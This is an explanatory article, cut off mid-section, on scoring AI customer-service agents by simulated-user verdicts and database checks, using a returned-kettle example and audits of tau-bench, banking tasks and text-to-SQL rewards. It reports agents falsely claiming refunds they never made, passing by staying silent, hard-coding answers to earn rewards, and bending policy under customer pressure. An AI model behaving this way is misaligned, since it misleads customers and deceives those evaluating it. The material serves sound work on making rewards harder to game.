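# Combining simulated-user verdicts with database checks when rewarding AI service agents

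## What are the two signals, and what can each of them see?

A service agent is a language model that talks with customers and calls tools that read or change a company's records, for example to look up an order, open a return or pay a refund. Researchers often train and test these agents in simulation, where a second language model, the simulated user, plays the customer and a database of invented records replaces the company's systems. A simulated user costs little and can repeat the same request a thousand times. When the conversation ends, researchers can judge whether the agent did its job from the simulated user's opinion and from the contents of the database.

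The two signals can conflict. An agent can please the customer but leave the records wrong, or follow the company's rules exactly but annoy the customer. Such conflicts make a test score harder to interpret, and they matter more in training, because the model learns to produce whatever earns the reward.

### How an episode runs

An episode is one complete simulated conversation, including its tool calls and the final state of the database. Suppose a customer has received a $40 lamp and a $65 kettle from an online shop in a single order. The customer wants to keep the lamp, return the kettle, and have the $65 refunded to a gift card in their account that already has $10 on it.

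The simulated user has that request as a private instruction, along with the facts it may share, such as a name and an order number. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) presents Thinkingbox, a test environment for business workflows that gives each task's user a block of behavioural rules and facts like these. The agent can't see the block, so it has to ask the user. The agent has the tools and the company's service policy. The shop in the example accepts returns for 30 days after delivery, refunds either the original payment card or a gift card already on the account, and requires a clear yes from the customer before any change to an order.

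The user and the agent then take turns, with the user making requests and the agent replying or calling a tool. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026), the user model writes each later turn from the task goal and the conversation so far, so a different reply from the agent leads to a different conversation. Some simulations also include the passing of time. In *CARE* (2026), a paper on production customer-service agents, the program that runs the episode advances a virtual clock whenever the conversation has to wait, such as for a pending review, and any events that have come due then take effect.

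If the agent handles the kettle correctly, the records change like this (the shop credits gift cards at once, which keeps the example short):

| Record | Before | After a correct episode |
|---|---|---|
| Kettle | delivered | return open |
| Lamp | delivered | delivered |
| Refund amount | none | $65 |
| Refund destination | none | gift card |
| Gift card balance | $10 | $75 |

The lamp's row counts as much as the others. An agent that sends back the whole order has failed.

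### How a reward changes the model

In reinforcement learning, each finished episode receives a reward, usually a single number. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to make the agent's choices in high-reward episodes more likely and its choices in low-reward episodes less likely. These choices include every word the agent wrote and every tool call, and nothing identifies which of them led to the reward. If the service policy in the agent's prompt forbids something, training reinforces that prohibition only to the extent that breaking it lowers the reward.

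GRPO (group relative policy optimization, where "policy" means the model, not refund rules) runs the same task several times, say eight, and scores each run by subtracting the group's average reward from that run's reward. If three runs succeed and earn 1 while five fail and earn 0, the average is 0.375, so each success scores +0.625 and each failure −0.375. Many implementations also divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If all eight runs earn the same reward, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

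### The user verdict

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two jobs of a simulated user. It writes the customer's side of the conversation, and it can evaluate the agent afterwards. A benchmark may use it only for the conversation. The user verdict is the simulated user's own evaluation of the episode.

The simplest form of the user's verdict is a closing signal. The simulated user of Banerjee and colleagues emits a stop marker when it judges the interaction complete; otherwise the episode ends after 30 turns or 1,200 seconds. The marker does not necessarily mean approval, since a customer who has given up also considers the conversation over. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, only the agent can end the episode, so the ending does not reflect the customer's opinion. An episode in *CARE* stops when the user closes the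 conversation, when the agent transfers it to a human, or when the step budget runs out, and only the first of these could count as a verdict.

Asking the simulated user a question at the end yields more information. The question can simply be whether the agent did what the user asked, with a yes or no answer. Zhou and colleagues offer five answers in their survey: no, because of a policy issue that the agent clearly explained; no, the task failed; partial progress; yes; and yes, beyond expectations. The policy answer is the useful addition because it lets the user report a proper refusal, which a yes-or-no question would group with the failures.

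The verdict can also be a rating. The same survey asks for an overall score from 1 to 5, and for opinions on the agent's efficiency, how human it seemed and whether the customer would use it again. Ratings can also be given during the conversation. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), which deals with general assistants rather than customer service, the user model writes a hidden evaluation before each of its messages. Each evaluation contains a yes or no on whether the assistant followed the instruction, a number, and a line of feedback.

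All these forms use the same evidence, the private instruction and the messages. Banerjee and colleagues' simulated user receives none of the agent's private reasoning, tool calls, tool results or database contents. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, the user learns of a tool error only if the conversation or the task description mentions it.

Some simulated users can check the outcome themselves. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), one of the τ-bench family of customer-service benchmarks, gives the simulated user in its telecom tasks a mock phone, with 15 tools that read its condition and 15 that change it. The user can check the status bar to see whether the repair worked, without taking the agent's word for it. The kettle customer has no such tools, but one that displayed the gift card balance would be enough to expose a refund that never happened.

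Zhou and colleagues gave their human participants a chat interface that showed the agent's intermediate reasoning and traces of its tool use, so those participants could base their verdicts on more evidence than a simulated user has.

### The state check

The state check is a program that compares the final database, or named facts in it, with what a correct episode should leave behind. It needs an answer key, which the task's author writes before any agent attempts the task. The key contains the target state of the database and any information the agent must tell the user. For the kettle, the key is the right-hand column of the table above, and the author might add that the agent has to mention the $65. *CARE* likewise evaluates the goal on the final business state, "not on the agent's account of it".

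Checks differ in how much of the database they cover. A comparison of the whole database fails an episode for any stray change, such as returning a lamp along with the kettle. The telecom tasks of Barres and colleagues test only named conditions, such as whether the customer's phone has service, and pass the episode if those hold, whatever else the agent changed. Banerjee and colleagues test the target facts and can add a list of protected records that must not change. In one of their recorded episodes, the agent ran a $15.50 checkout twice. Its reply, choice of action and order of steps all passed, but the error was visible in the records, where the loyalty balance was 310 instead of 155.

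An answer key can be wrong, so Barres and colleagues check theirs with a program. They build each telecom task from small functions that create the fault (airplane mode on), repair it (airplane mode off), or assert the result (service connected). The program verifies that the assertions hold once all the repairs have run, and that the task does not count as solved before then. This proves that an agent can reach the target, but not that the target is the only acceptable ending. Zhou and colleagues name alternative valid resolutions as one reason why a fixed key and a human customer may differ.

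The word "state" can cause confusion because it has a second use. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026), on training tool-using agents with simulated users, experiments with a reward for a "state" that the agent writes at each turn. This reward scores the agent's notes, so the score could be perfect even if the shop's database held no refund.

The state check does not cover the conversation, except for any required information, which a program has to look for in the agent's messages. If the records match the key, the episode passes, even if the agent asked for the order number four times, was rude throughout, or told the customer that the refund would take a year.

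### Four endings for one kettle

The two signals together give four possible outcomes, and the kettle example can illustrate each. The shop's policy allows the return as described, so the example of a correct refusal needs a different starting record. In that version, the kettle arrived 45 days ago and the answer key is the unchanged database.

| | State check passes | State check fails |
|---|---|---|
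| User approves | Real refund: the agent gets a clear yes, calls the return tool for the kettle and tells the customer that $65 is on the gift card. | Approved but wrong. False claim: the agent writes "your refund is done" and never calls the tool. The balance stays at $10. |
| User disapproves | Correct but rejected. Correct refusal: the kettle arrived 45 days ago. The agent explains the 30-day limit and changes nothing. | Mistaken refusal: the kettle arrived last week. The agent misreads the date, cites the 30-day limit and changes nothing. |

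A conversation in which the agent issues a refund and one in which it falsely claims to have done so can contain exactly the same messages. No verdict based only on the messages can then tell them apart, however capable the model that plays the customer. A stronger simulated user helps when the agent's story has gaps or contradictions, but a false claim may have neither. Banerjee and colleagues use the example of a refund that exists only in the agent's reply to explain why an evaluation that rewards helpful-sounding replies is not enough.

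The database check has a similar blind spot. Three of the four endings leave identical records, with the kettle delivered and $10 on the card. One of them counts as a pass only because of the answer key, which reflects its author's earlier judgment about a delivery date and a rule. If the author misread the service policy, the check repeats the mistake. The check also can't distinguish a refusal from silence, so in the 45-day version an agent that never answered the customer would pass.

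The simulated user is not much better than the database check at judging a refusal. The private instruction contains the customer's goal but normally not the company's rules, so a customer who is told about a 30-day limit can dispute it only if the instruction also includes the delivery date. Without the date, a correct refusal and a mistaken one look the same to the customer. The form of the verdict also matters here. Under the five-way question, the customer with the 45-day kettle can answer that policy stood in the way and the agent explained it clearly. Whoever converts the five answers into a number decides whether that answer counts as approval, and the choice can move an episode from one row of the table to the other.

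### Why use both

A hypothetical GRPO group shows what goes wrong when either signal is used alone. Suppose eight runs of the original kettle task end in three real refunds, two false claims and three mistaken refusals, and each run gets a reward of 1 or 0 from only one signal.

| Ending | Runs | Score when approval is the reward | Score when the state check is the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real refund | 3 | +0.375 | +0.625 |
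| False claim | 2 | +0.375 | −0.375 |
| Mistaken refusal | 3 | −0.625 | −0.375 |

Rewarding the simulated user's approval reinforces a false claim of a refund as strongly as a real refund, and the false claim is easier to produce because it takes one sentence and no tool call. Rewarding the state check penalizes the false claim, but no more than an honest mistake. A shop would consider the false claim worse, because a customer who is wrongly refused a refund can argue or ask for a human, while one who is falsely told it went through leaves and waits for money that is not coming.

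Using both signals makes sense because they draw on different evidence. The state check rewards the agent for what it did to the records, however pleasant the conversation was. The user verdict can reflect things that no database field records, such as whether the agent explained a refusal and how much trouble the customer had to go to. The verdict also needs no answer key, since the simulated user is already in the conversation, whereas the state check requires an author to work out the correct final state of the database for every task in advance. Anyone who wants to know what the agent has been learning can start with the short list of episodes where the two signals disagree.

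The two signals still have to be combined into a single reward. If each is scored 0 or 1, a false claim that convinces the simulated user but fails the database check gets 0 when the scores are multiplied and 0.5 when they are averaged.

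## How do customer-service benchmarks turn a conversation into one score?

The best-known customer-service benchmarks multiply the results of their checks, so the false refund claim would score 0. The simulated user's opinion is not one of the factors. Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, started this family of benchmarks with τ-bench in June 2024 and extended it with τ²-bench in June 2025 and τ³-bench in March 2026.

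### τ-bench: the records and the required information

In τ-bench, an agent serves simulated customers of a shop or an airline under a written service policy. When the conversation ends, a program computes the score:

r = r_action × r_output

Each factor is 0 or 1, so the score is 1 only if both are 1.

Despite its name, r_action scores the final state of the database, not the actions that led to it. The program runs the task author's list of correct tool calls on a fresh copy of the database, then compares the result with the agent's final database. The agent can look up extra records or work in a different order without losing credit. But the match has to be exact, so a refund to the wrong card fails just as a missing refund does.

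The program computes r_output by searching the agent's messages for the text that the answer key requires, such as a refund amount. If the key requires no text, this factor is 1 whatever the agent wrote.

Suppose the key for the kettle task contains the target records from the previous section and the text "65". Four runs would score as follows:

| What the agent does | r_action | r_output | r |
|---|---|---|---|
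| Opens the return, puts $65 on the gift card and tells the customer the amount | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Does the same but never mentions the amount | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Writes "your $65 refund is done" and calls no tool | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Refunds the $65 to the original payment card and says so | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The text search checks only whether the required text appears, so "I'm afraid I can't refund the $65" satisfies it. Only the database factor stops that run from passing.

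Requiring an exact match is fair only if a task has a single correct final database. If the kettle customer didn't care where the refund went, the gift card and the payment card would both be correct, but only one would match the key. So the task's author writes a preference into the customer's private instruction. Barres and colleagues explain that τ-bench depends on carefully written instructions that leave a single path to the solution.

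According to a Princeton University page on the benchmark, *τ-bench (airline, original)*, 24 of the 50 airline tasks have known faults, including wrong answer keys, contradictory policies and ambiguous descriptions. A wrong key does more damage in training, where the agent is rewarded for reproducing the mistake, than in testing, where it loses a point.

### τ²-bench: each task has its own list of checks

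τ²-bench keeps both of these checks and adds three more. For each task, the author chooses which of the five count.

| Check | What it examines | How it could apply to the kettle |
|---|---|---|
| Database check | The final database, against the target | The kettle's return is open, the gift card holds $75 and nothing else has changed |
| Communicated information | The agent's messages, for required text | "65" appears |
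| Status assertions | Named facts in the final state | The gift card balance is $75 |
| Natural-language assertions | The conversation, against a written description | "The agent explained the 30-day limit" |
| Action matching | The log of tool calls, for every expected call | The return tool ran on the kettle |

A task fails if any of the checks its author chose fails. Choosing only the checks on the database and the communicated information reproduces τ-bench's original rule.

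The natural-language assertions cover things that a text search can't, such as whether the agent explained a refusal properly. They also bring a language model back into the scoring, because it has to read the conversation and decide whether the description fits. Action matching doesn't need that judgment, but it fails an agent that reaches the right records by a route the author didn't think of.

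In the telecom tasks, only the simulated user can operate the mock phone. The agent's reward therefore depends on the user's actions, and clear explanations matter because the user has to follow them.

Barres and colleagues measured how much having to work through the customer lowers the agent's success rate on the telecom tasks. They compared the normal version with one that had no user, where the agent got a written ticket and controlled all the tools, including the phone's. The success rate was 18 points lower in the normal version for GPT-4.1 and 25 points lower for o4-mini. No check in these tasks grades the conversation, but a bad conversation still lowers the score because the phone stays broken.

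Some telecom faults, such as a SIM card locked with a PIN, can't be fixed, and the agent should transfer the customer to a human. Barres and colleagues say telecom scoring uses only status assertions, but *Banking Data And Task Explorer*, an unsigned guide to the public code, reports that the unfixable tasks, of which it counts 32, also use action matching to check for the transfer. The extra check makes sense because an agent that gave up without transferring the customer would leave the phone in the same state.

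Other versions of the benchmark describe the scoring rules differently. Inspect Evals' *Tau2*, a version for the UK AI Security Institute's testing framework, requires both the correct tool calls and the correct final state in telecom. For the airline tasks, it requires correct tool calls and uses a grading model to decide whether the agent met the task's written goals. A τ²-bench score is therefore easier to interpret with the name and version of the code that produced it. Anyone who uses the benchmark as a training reward should read each task's list of active checks.

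### The same rule in a security benchmark

Aleksandrov, Kochnev and colleagues (2026), in *DUMA-Bench*, extended τ²-bench to test whether attackers can misuse an agent, and they write out the multiplication explicitly. Each task has a reward basis B, the set of check types that count. For each type t in B, the score r_t is 1 if every assertion of that type holds and 0 otherwise. The reward is the product:

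r = ∏ r_t, over all t in B

In one of their scenarios, a customer-support agent deals with someone pretending to be another customer. After the conversation, a program rebuilds the final state by replaying the recorded tool calls, then runs an assertion named assert_no_refund_without_verification, which fails if the refund log contains any refund without a completed identity check. The result doesn't depend on how convincing the impostor was or what the agent said. Unlike the kettle's answer key, the assertion describes something that must not happen, so it leaves open how the conversation should end.

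Other assertions cover what the agent wrote. In a scenario about leaked customer records, the agent must not disclose a guarantor's name, passport, birthdate, address or phone number. Such a leak doesn't change the database, so Aleksandrov and colleagues have GPT-4o read the conversation and decide whether the agent complied. An agent that refuses an unauthorized refund but reveals the customer's address in the process scores 1 on the state assertion and 0 on the communication assertion, so the product is 0.

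The benchmark has 35 tasks in eight domains. Across 14 models, agents passed 73.1% of 1,960 runs without an active user and 58.9% of 1,960 runs with one. Aleksandrov and colleagues report the rest as successful attacks, 26.9% and 41.1%. However, some assertions require the agent to do something, so a run where it fails to complete a required step counts as a successful attack, just like a run where it hands over a passport number. When the score is a product, a 0 doesn't show which factor failed, so it helps to store each r_t alongside the total.

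### τ³-bench and its banking tasks

For τ³-bench, Sierra corrected the older airline, retail and telecom tasks and added voice conversations and a banking domain. Barres and colleagues reported at its release that the corrections fixed wrong expected actions, removed ambiguities and tightened the scoring criteria. Many of the corrections came from outside audits, particularly Amazon's τ²-Bench Verified. Harbor's *tau3-bench*, a packaged version of the benchmark, has 375 tasks across the four text domains.

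*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) introduced the banking domain, which has 97 tasks. The agent starts without the rules and has to find them in 698 documents, which also mention tools it must find and unlock before using. Scoring returns to the simplest form, in which each task specifies a target database and the reward depends on whether the agent produced it. Inspect Evals describes most banking tasks as scored by database comparison, and the rest by checking that the agent took the required actions. *Learning on the Job* (2026) found that 96 of the 97 tasks in version 1.0.1 of the benchmark are scored without a language model judging the outcome.

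One published task shows how this scoring works. A customer named Yuki Nakamura asks to close a credit card because the annual fee is too high. Under the bank's documented rules, a card with an unpaid balance can't be closed, and this one has a balance of $75. A customer of at least two years who complains about the fee should also be offered a one-year waiver. Nakamura opened the account in November 2022, and the simulated date is November 14, 2025, so the offer applies. The simulated customer has private instructions to accept a waiver if the agent offers one, but not to ask for it.

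The answer key has 15 tool calls. Seven of them unlock tools and four look things up. The remaining four change the customer's records, by logging the identity check, paying the $75 from checking, logging the annual fee as the reason for the closure request, and waiving the fee until November 14, 2026. The key lists no text that the agent must say, so the records decide the score. Here are four possible runs, with the customer's reaction inferred from the private instruction:

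| What the agent does | Score | Customer's likely reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the documents | 1 | Pleased to keep the card without the fee |
| Takes the $75 and closes the card | 0 | Satisfied, since this was the request |
| Waives the fee, but until November 2027 | 0 | Pleased |
| Waives the fee but never logs the reason | 0 | Pleased |

In all three failures, the customer would probably leave happy, and a simulated user rating the agent would give high marks to runs that the benchmark scores 0.

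It is less clear how the database comparison handles the four look-ups. Shi and colleagues say that skipping any step fails the task, but looking up a customer's disputes doesn't change an account. The comparison can detect a missing look-up only if the benchmark records the look-up, or the unlocking of its tool, in the database.

The database check can also miss an omission when the same faulty code produces both the target and the agent's database. Inspect Evals found that the original banking code lacked a table for reports of interest discrepancies, so the tool that files such a report saved nothing. An agent would therefore have matched the target whether or not it filed the report, unless the task checked for the call separately.

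Shi and colleagues worked hard to make the target unique. In another published task, a studio owner wants one business checking account and one business savings account. The owner's requirements rule out most of the bank's 15 candidates but leave three of each type, so the agent must break the tie using promotion notices, some of which expired two days before the simulated date. If the agent offers a choice, the owner insists on a single recommendation. Two reviewers who hadn't written the tasks checked every expected database and worked through at least one valid solution by hand. After the experiments, the team checked the recorded runs again for shortcuts.

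Because the target must be matched exactly, the agent also gets no credit for being close. An agent that does everything right except the waiver's expiry date scores the same as one that never replies. The tasks need 9.5 tool calls on average and as many as 33, so there are many chances to make a mistake. The best configuration that Shi and colleagues tested, GPT-5.2 with access to the documents through a command line, passed 25.5% of the time. When they put the necessary documents directly into the prompt, the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, passed 39.7%.

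The percentages that these benchmarks publish are averages over repeated runs. The usual measure, pass^k, is the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k independent attempts at a task. Aleksandrov and colleagues give the estimate for a task with c successes in n runs:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. An agent that succeeds in three of four runs of a task has a pass^1 of 3/4, a pass^2 of 3/6, a pass^3 of 1/4 and a pass^4 of 0. The benchmark averages these values over all tasks. In banking, the best pass^4 was 13.4%, about half the best pass^1. That drop would matter to a business with thousands of customers, but it wouldn't directly affect training, because each episode still earns its own 0 or 1.

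### Where the simulated user's opinion comes in

The simulated user in these benchmarks never rates the agent or reports whether it is satisfied. The communicated-information check and the natural-language assertions do cover the conversation, but they compare what the agent said with the author's expectations. In its 2025 post on τ²-bench, Sierra listed reward functions that take into account the interaction as well as task completion as a direction for future work.

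The simulated user's opinion can still affect the score, because the user sends the signal that ends the conversation, and the checks run on whatever the database contains at that point.

A good agent can fail if the simulated user ends the conversation too early. For example, the agent might write "I'll set up the return for your kettle now", and the simulated user thanks it and leaves. The agent never gets another turn to make the return, so the balance stays at $10 and the run scores 0, even though the agent didn't lie or misread the policy. Sierra audited its simulated users, found that premature endings were a common fault, and patched it.

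Barres and colleagues counted critical user errors, which prevent the agent from completing the task and include users contradicting their own goals. They found such errors in 13% of airline, 12% of retail and 6% of telecom conversations, so even a perfect agent could have passed only about 88% of the retail sample. The banking users made critical errors in only 4 of 194 conversations. Shi and colleagues script the important moments with explicit rules. For example, if the agent freezes all three of a customer's debit cards, the customer reveals that one has turned up in a jacket pocket.

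A user that never closes is a harder case. The agent may have made the refund and explained it, yet the customer keeps asking questions until the conversation reaches its limit on messages, or until repeated tool errors end the run. Barres and colleagues' rules for evaluating a task don't give the score for such a run, and the answer matters a great deal for training. If the program checks the database anyway, the refund counts and the run can earn 1. If the program gives every unfinished run 0, the reward has an extra factor that doesn't appear in the list of checks:

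r = e × ∏ r_t

In this formula, e is 1 if the conversation ended normally and 0 if it hit a limit. The agent would then get no reward unless the user was willing to end the conversation. An agent trained on this score would learn to get the records right and to get the customer to leave, either by solving the problem or by wearing the customer down.

One comparison suggests that the message limit rarely matters for a strong agent. Inspect Evals ran GPT-5 once per task with no message limit and compared the results with the official leaderboard, which uses four tries and a limit of 100 messages.

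| Domain | No limit (standard error) | Limit of 100 messages |
|---|---|---|
| Retail | 82.5% (3.6) | 81.6% |
| Airline | 58.0% (7.1) | 62.5% |
| Telecom | 93.9% (2.3) | 95.8% |

All three differences are within one standard error. They don't show which rule the benchmark applies, because an agent that seldom reaches the limit gets nearly the same score under both. A weaker model early in training may well reach it often, for instance by repeating a failed tool call. Before using one of these benchmarks as a reward, a developer should check how the code scores unfinished runs and record why each episode ended. Otherwise, the training data won't distinguish a 0 for a wrong refund from a 0 for a run that reached the limit because the customer was talkative.

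## When does a correct database hide a failed task?

As the 45-day kettle case showed, the state check gives the same result for an explained refusal as for silence, because neither changes the records. How much this inflates a benchmark's score depends on how many of the benchmark's tasks should leave the records unchanged.

### Passing without doing the work

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) audited ten agent benchmarks, including τ-bench. An agent that quit immediately, without sending a message or calling a tool, passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks and 6% of its retail tasks. A real agent built on GPT-4o passed 35% of the airline tasks.

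A silent agent can get full marks because many airline customers ask for things the policy forbids, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket. A good agent looks up the ticket, sees the restriction and refuses, which leaves the database unchanged. The keys for these tasks also require no text, so both factors of the score are 1 even if the agent does nothing.

Repeating the tasks doesn't expose the silent agent, because it does the same thing every time and so scores 38% on pass^k for any k. That is higher than the average pass^5 of 20.8% that Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, when they ran 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on the 50 airline tasks.

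Zhu and colleagues' other agent sent the customer all the data. Some tasks change no records but require a short piece of text, such as "4", which an agent that sends everything is bound to include. This agent passed 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the retail tasks. The silent agent passes most of those tasks too, so sending the data adds only 2 percentage points in airline and 3.6 in retail. Both agents fail whenever the request requires a change to the database.

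A year later, *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai et al., 2026) audited the scoring of 146 airline and banking tasks in τ²-bench and found the loophole still there. In 24 of the airline tasks, the correct solution leaves the database unchanged. In 23 of those, the answer key also requires no text, so an agent that does nothing gets full marks. τ²-bench's natural-language assertions could catch this, but the audit found that no task counts them toward the reward.

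This effect is easy to miss in training. Suppose eight runs of the 45-day kettle task end in three explained refusals, three silences and two forbidden refunds. The state check gives the first six a reward of 1 and the refunds 0, so the average is 0.75. Relative to that average, each refund scores −0.75, as it should, but each silence scores +0.25, the same as each explained refusal. The agent learns not to break the rule, but the reward gives it no incentive to talk to the customer.

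### Slips that leave no trace

Zhang and colleagues also tested the scoring on smaller mistakes. They took each task's correct list of tool calls and either dropped one step or changed one value to a neighbouring one. The scoring should reject these near-misses. They also added harmless extra calls, such as a look-up that isn't in the correct list, which the scoring should accept.

The scoring handled every variant correctly on 89 of the 146 tasks. On another 33, it rejected an agent that did nothing, but it accepted at least one near-miss. It caught an average of 53% of the near-misses for those 33 tasks.

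An exact database comparison catches only mistakes that change a stored value. Suppose an agent opens a return for the original kettle without reading the delivery date. The kettle arrived last week, so the return is allowed and the records match the answer key, even though the same agent would also have accepted a kettle delivered last year.

### Right by luck

Text-to-SQL, where a model turns a question into a database query, has the same problem. The usual training method runs the model's query on one database and rewards the model if the result matches that of a reference query. In an example from *Single-Database Rewards Are Hackable* (Rai, Singh and Aggarwal, 2026), an agent was asked how many distinct customers bought a grocery product in 2025, but its query counted orders. Every buyer in that database had placed only one order, so both counts were 10 and the agent received the full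 reward. On a copy where some customers had ordered more than once, the right answer was 12 and the agent's query returned 15.

Rai and colleagues tested the reward on queries whose correctness they already knew. They wrote 1,814 realistic broken queries and 2,839 exploits, which are queries designed to earn the reward without working out the answer. They compared the usual reward with one that also ran each query on hidden, altered copies of the database and gave full credit only if every result matched. The main test used two copies. The right answer changed in the first copy and stayed the same in the second, which had new rows, such as cancelled orders, that could expose a bug.

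| | One database | With hidden copies |
|---|---|---|
| Broken queries paid in full | 29.5% | 16.8% |
| Exploits paid in full | 54.1% | 1.9% |
| Correct queries rejected | 0 of 2,847 | 0 of 2,847 |

The exploits that succeeded on one database were queries that contained the answer as a constant or selected the right rows by their ID numbers, and all of them earned the reward. The hidden copies completely eliminated the constant exploit, because a constant stops working when the right answer changes. On a single database with three times as many customers, only 7.8% of the broken queries earned the reward, but every query with a constant or hard-coded ID still did.

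The better reward didn't train a better agent. Rai and colleagues trained a small model (3.35 billion parameters) with GRPO three times under each reward, using a softer version that gave credit for the share of copies matched. The model started at 9.4% correct on their test questions, where a correct query had to match on five databases. It finished at 8.4% with the hidden copies and 11.7% without them. The gap varied a lot between the three pairs of runs (−3.7, +1.2 and −7.2 points), so this isn't good evidence that the copies did harm, but there's no sign that they helped on this test. On Spider, a public set of questions about other databases, the copies raised the score by 1.6 points, which is also within the noise.

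Rai and colleagues attribute this to the two rewards disagreeing on only 5–7% of the runs. The model was rarely rewarded for a wrong query, so closing the loophole hardly changed what it learned. A small pilot supports the idea that a loophole affects training only when using it earns more reward. They planted a table of saved answers in the database and taught the model to read it sometimes. Training removed this behavior under both rewards, because even under the ordinary reward, runs that read the table earned less on average (0.65) than the others (0.88).

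The percentages don't carry over to service agents, because they depend on which exploits Rai and colleagues chose to write and on a synthetic shop with few customers, where mistakes often go unnoticed. The share of broken queries that passed on one database fell from 29.2% with 50 customers to 0.8% with 500. The general problem still applies, since a test with one starting database can't distinguish an agent that checked the delivery date from one that guessed correctly.

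The repair is harder to apply to service agents. A SQL query can run again on any database, and the extra copies add about a millisecond per run. A service agent's tool calls depend on a specific order and conversation, so replaying them on altered records would prove little. A developer would have to rerun the whole conversation, for example once with a kettle delivered last week and once with a kettle delivered 45 days ago, and reward the agent only if it gets both right. An agent that approves everything would fail the second version, and one that does nothing would fail the first. This is an inference from the SQL study, which did not test it.

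In the pilot, training eliminated reading the saved answers because it earned less reward than honest work. This result is less reassuring for service agents, because when a task requires no database changes, the database check gives an agent that says nothing the same reward as one that properly refuses.

### Right answers that fail

An exact match also fails agents that find a good ending the task's author didn't think of. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* describes a τ²-bench task in which a distressed customer wanted to move his flights by two days. The airline doesn't allow flight changes on basic economy tickets like his, and the correct response in the answer key was a refusal. Claude Opus 4.5 noticed that the policy allows cabin changes on any ticket. It upgraded the cabin, then changed the flights, which the policy allows for the higher classes. The benchmark counted this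 as a failure.

Anthropic calls the route legitimate but admits that clever ways around a constraint could count as reward hacking in other contexts. Anthropic was also announcing a product, and this is only one episode. The policy text the model quoted does seem to permit the upgrade. Whether customers should be able to get around the rule this way is for the airline to decide. The state check can't help, because it gives 0 both to this run and to one that simply broke the rule. If this task is among the 23 where doing nothing gets full marks, an agent that ignored the customer would have passed the task that Opus 4.5 failed.

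Many keys also contain plain mistakes. Kirgis and colleagues judged 25 of the 50 τ-bench airline tasks to be faulty:

- In nine tasks the key contradicts the policy, for example by cancelling a basic economy booking that meets none of the conditions for cancellation.
- In eight the simulated customer's instructions are ambiguous, for example about how the customer wants to pay.
- In eight there is an error in the database, the tools or the grading. One tool for upgrading a cabin changes the price but not the cabin.

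Without those tasks, the 13 models' average pass^5 rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. Part of this rise comes from the method, since the search started with tasks that almost every agent failed. The list also depends partly on judgment. Amazon researchers who had checked the same tasks by hand flagged 24, and the two teams disagreed about nine tasks.

This makes it hard to accept the claim in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) that τ-bench's database comparison provides "unambiguous success criteria". The comparison always gives the same result for the same records, but the answer key is one person's reading of a policy. Even Zhu and colleagues, who reported the silent agent, credited τ-bench with manually verified keys and a single correct final database.

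An answer key that wrongly requires a forbidden cancellation can have no effect on training for a long time, until an agent first breaks the rule. If all eight runs in a GRPO group refuse, they all earn 0 and the model learns nothing from the task. If one run gives in and cancels, it gets an advantage of +0.875, and the seven correct refusals get −0.125 each.

### Repairs

The easiest fix is to test the check before training on it. Zhang and colleagues' procedure is a good model. It requires that the task author's own solution and harmless variations pass, and that doing nothing and near-misses fail. A test with an agent that sends everything is worth adding. These tests don't need a trained agent, and they would have exposed most of the loopholes above.

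Checks on a few named facts also need a list of records that must not change, or they miss side effects such as a returned lamp. Zhu and colleagues found this gap in OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks, where an agent could do extra damage without the check detecting it.

When a task has more than one good ending, the key should accept all of them. For the basic economy ticket, the key could accept either the original booking or an upgraded booking with new flights and the correct charge. But each added ending gives an agent another way to pass for the wrong reasons. The silent agent would pass with the original booking, so the task author has to require something more for that ending, such as an explanation of the rule.

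To correct the keys, someone has to read each one against the policy, including the keys for tasks that agents passed. Kirgis and colleagues instructed the models that helped them search to skip every run that had passed, so that search could find keys that are too strict but not keys that are too lenient. Zhang and colleagues' test could miss keys that are too strict. No task rejected their harmless variations, but those variations followed the key's own solution with small additions and didn't include a different valid ending like the one Opus 4.5 found.

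### What the customer would notice

Simulated users' verdicts could catch some of these errors. None of these audits collected them, so the verdicts in this table are inferred from what a customer can see in the messages.

| What happened | State check | Likely user verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The agent never answers a request it should refuse | Pass | Disapproves |
| The agent answers a question by sending all the data | Pass | Probably disapproves, but might approve if asked only whether the answer was there |
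| The agent accepts a return without reading the delivery date, and the date happens to be fine | Pass | Approves |
| The key requires a forbidden cancellation, and the agent makes it | Pass | Approves |
| The agent finds a valid ending that the key lacks | Fail | Approves |
| The customer talks the agent into a forbidden refund | Fail | Approves |

The simulated user's verdict is most useful for catching agents that stay silent, but only if the user approves well-explained refusals. Otherwise, silence and a well-explained refusal get the same low score.

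In both cases where the state check fails, the customer is happy and can't tell whether the agent found a legitimate route or gave in to pressure, so the user verdict can't distinguish them. Agents give in often enough for this to matter. On 13 tasks in which the simulated customer pushes for an exception, Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in as Gemini 2.5 Flash, although the two had similar pass^5 scores. A reward based on approval alone would favour the agent that gives in.

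The forbidden cancellation is the hardest error to find because both signals are positive. The customer has the cancellation and the records match the key, so a developer who reviews only the episodes where the signals disagree will never see it.

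## How often do users and the database disagree, and which is right?

None of those audits included customers' opinions, but Zhou and colleagues collected them. They recruited 451 adults through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, to play the customer in 165 airline and retail tasks from τ-bench. The agent was always GPT-5.2, and the benchmark's own program computed the reward. Three separate groups each covered all the tasks once, for a total of 495 conversations. Participants read the customer's private instruction, chatted with the agent, typed a stop command when they thought the task was over, and then answered the survey with its five-way question about success.

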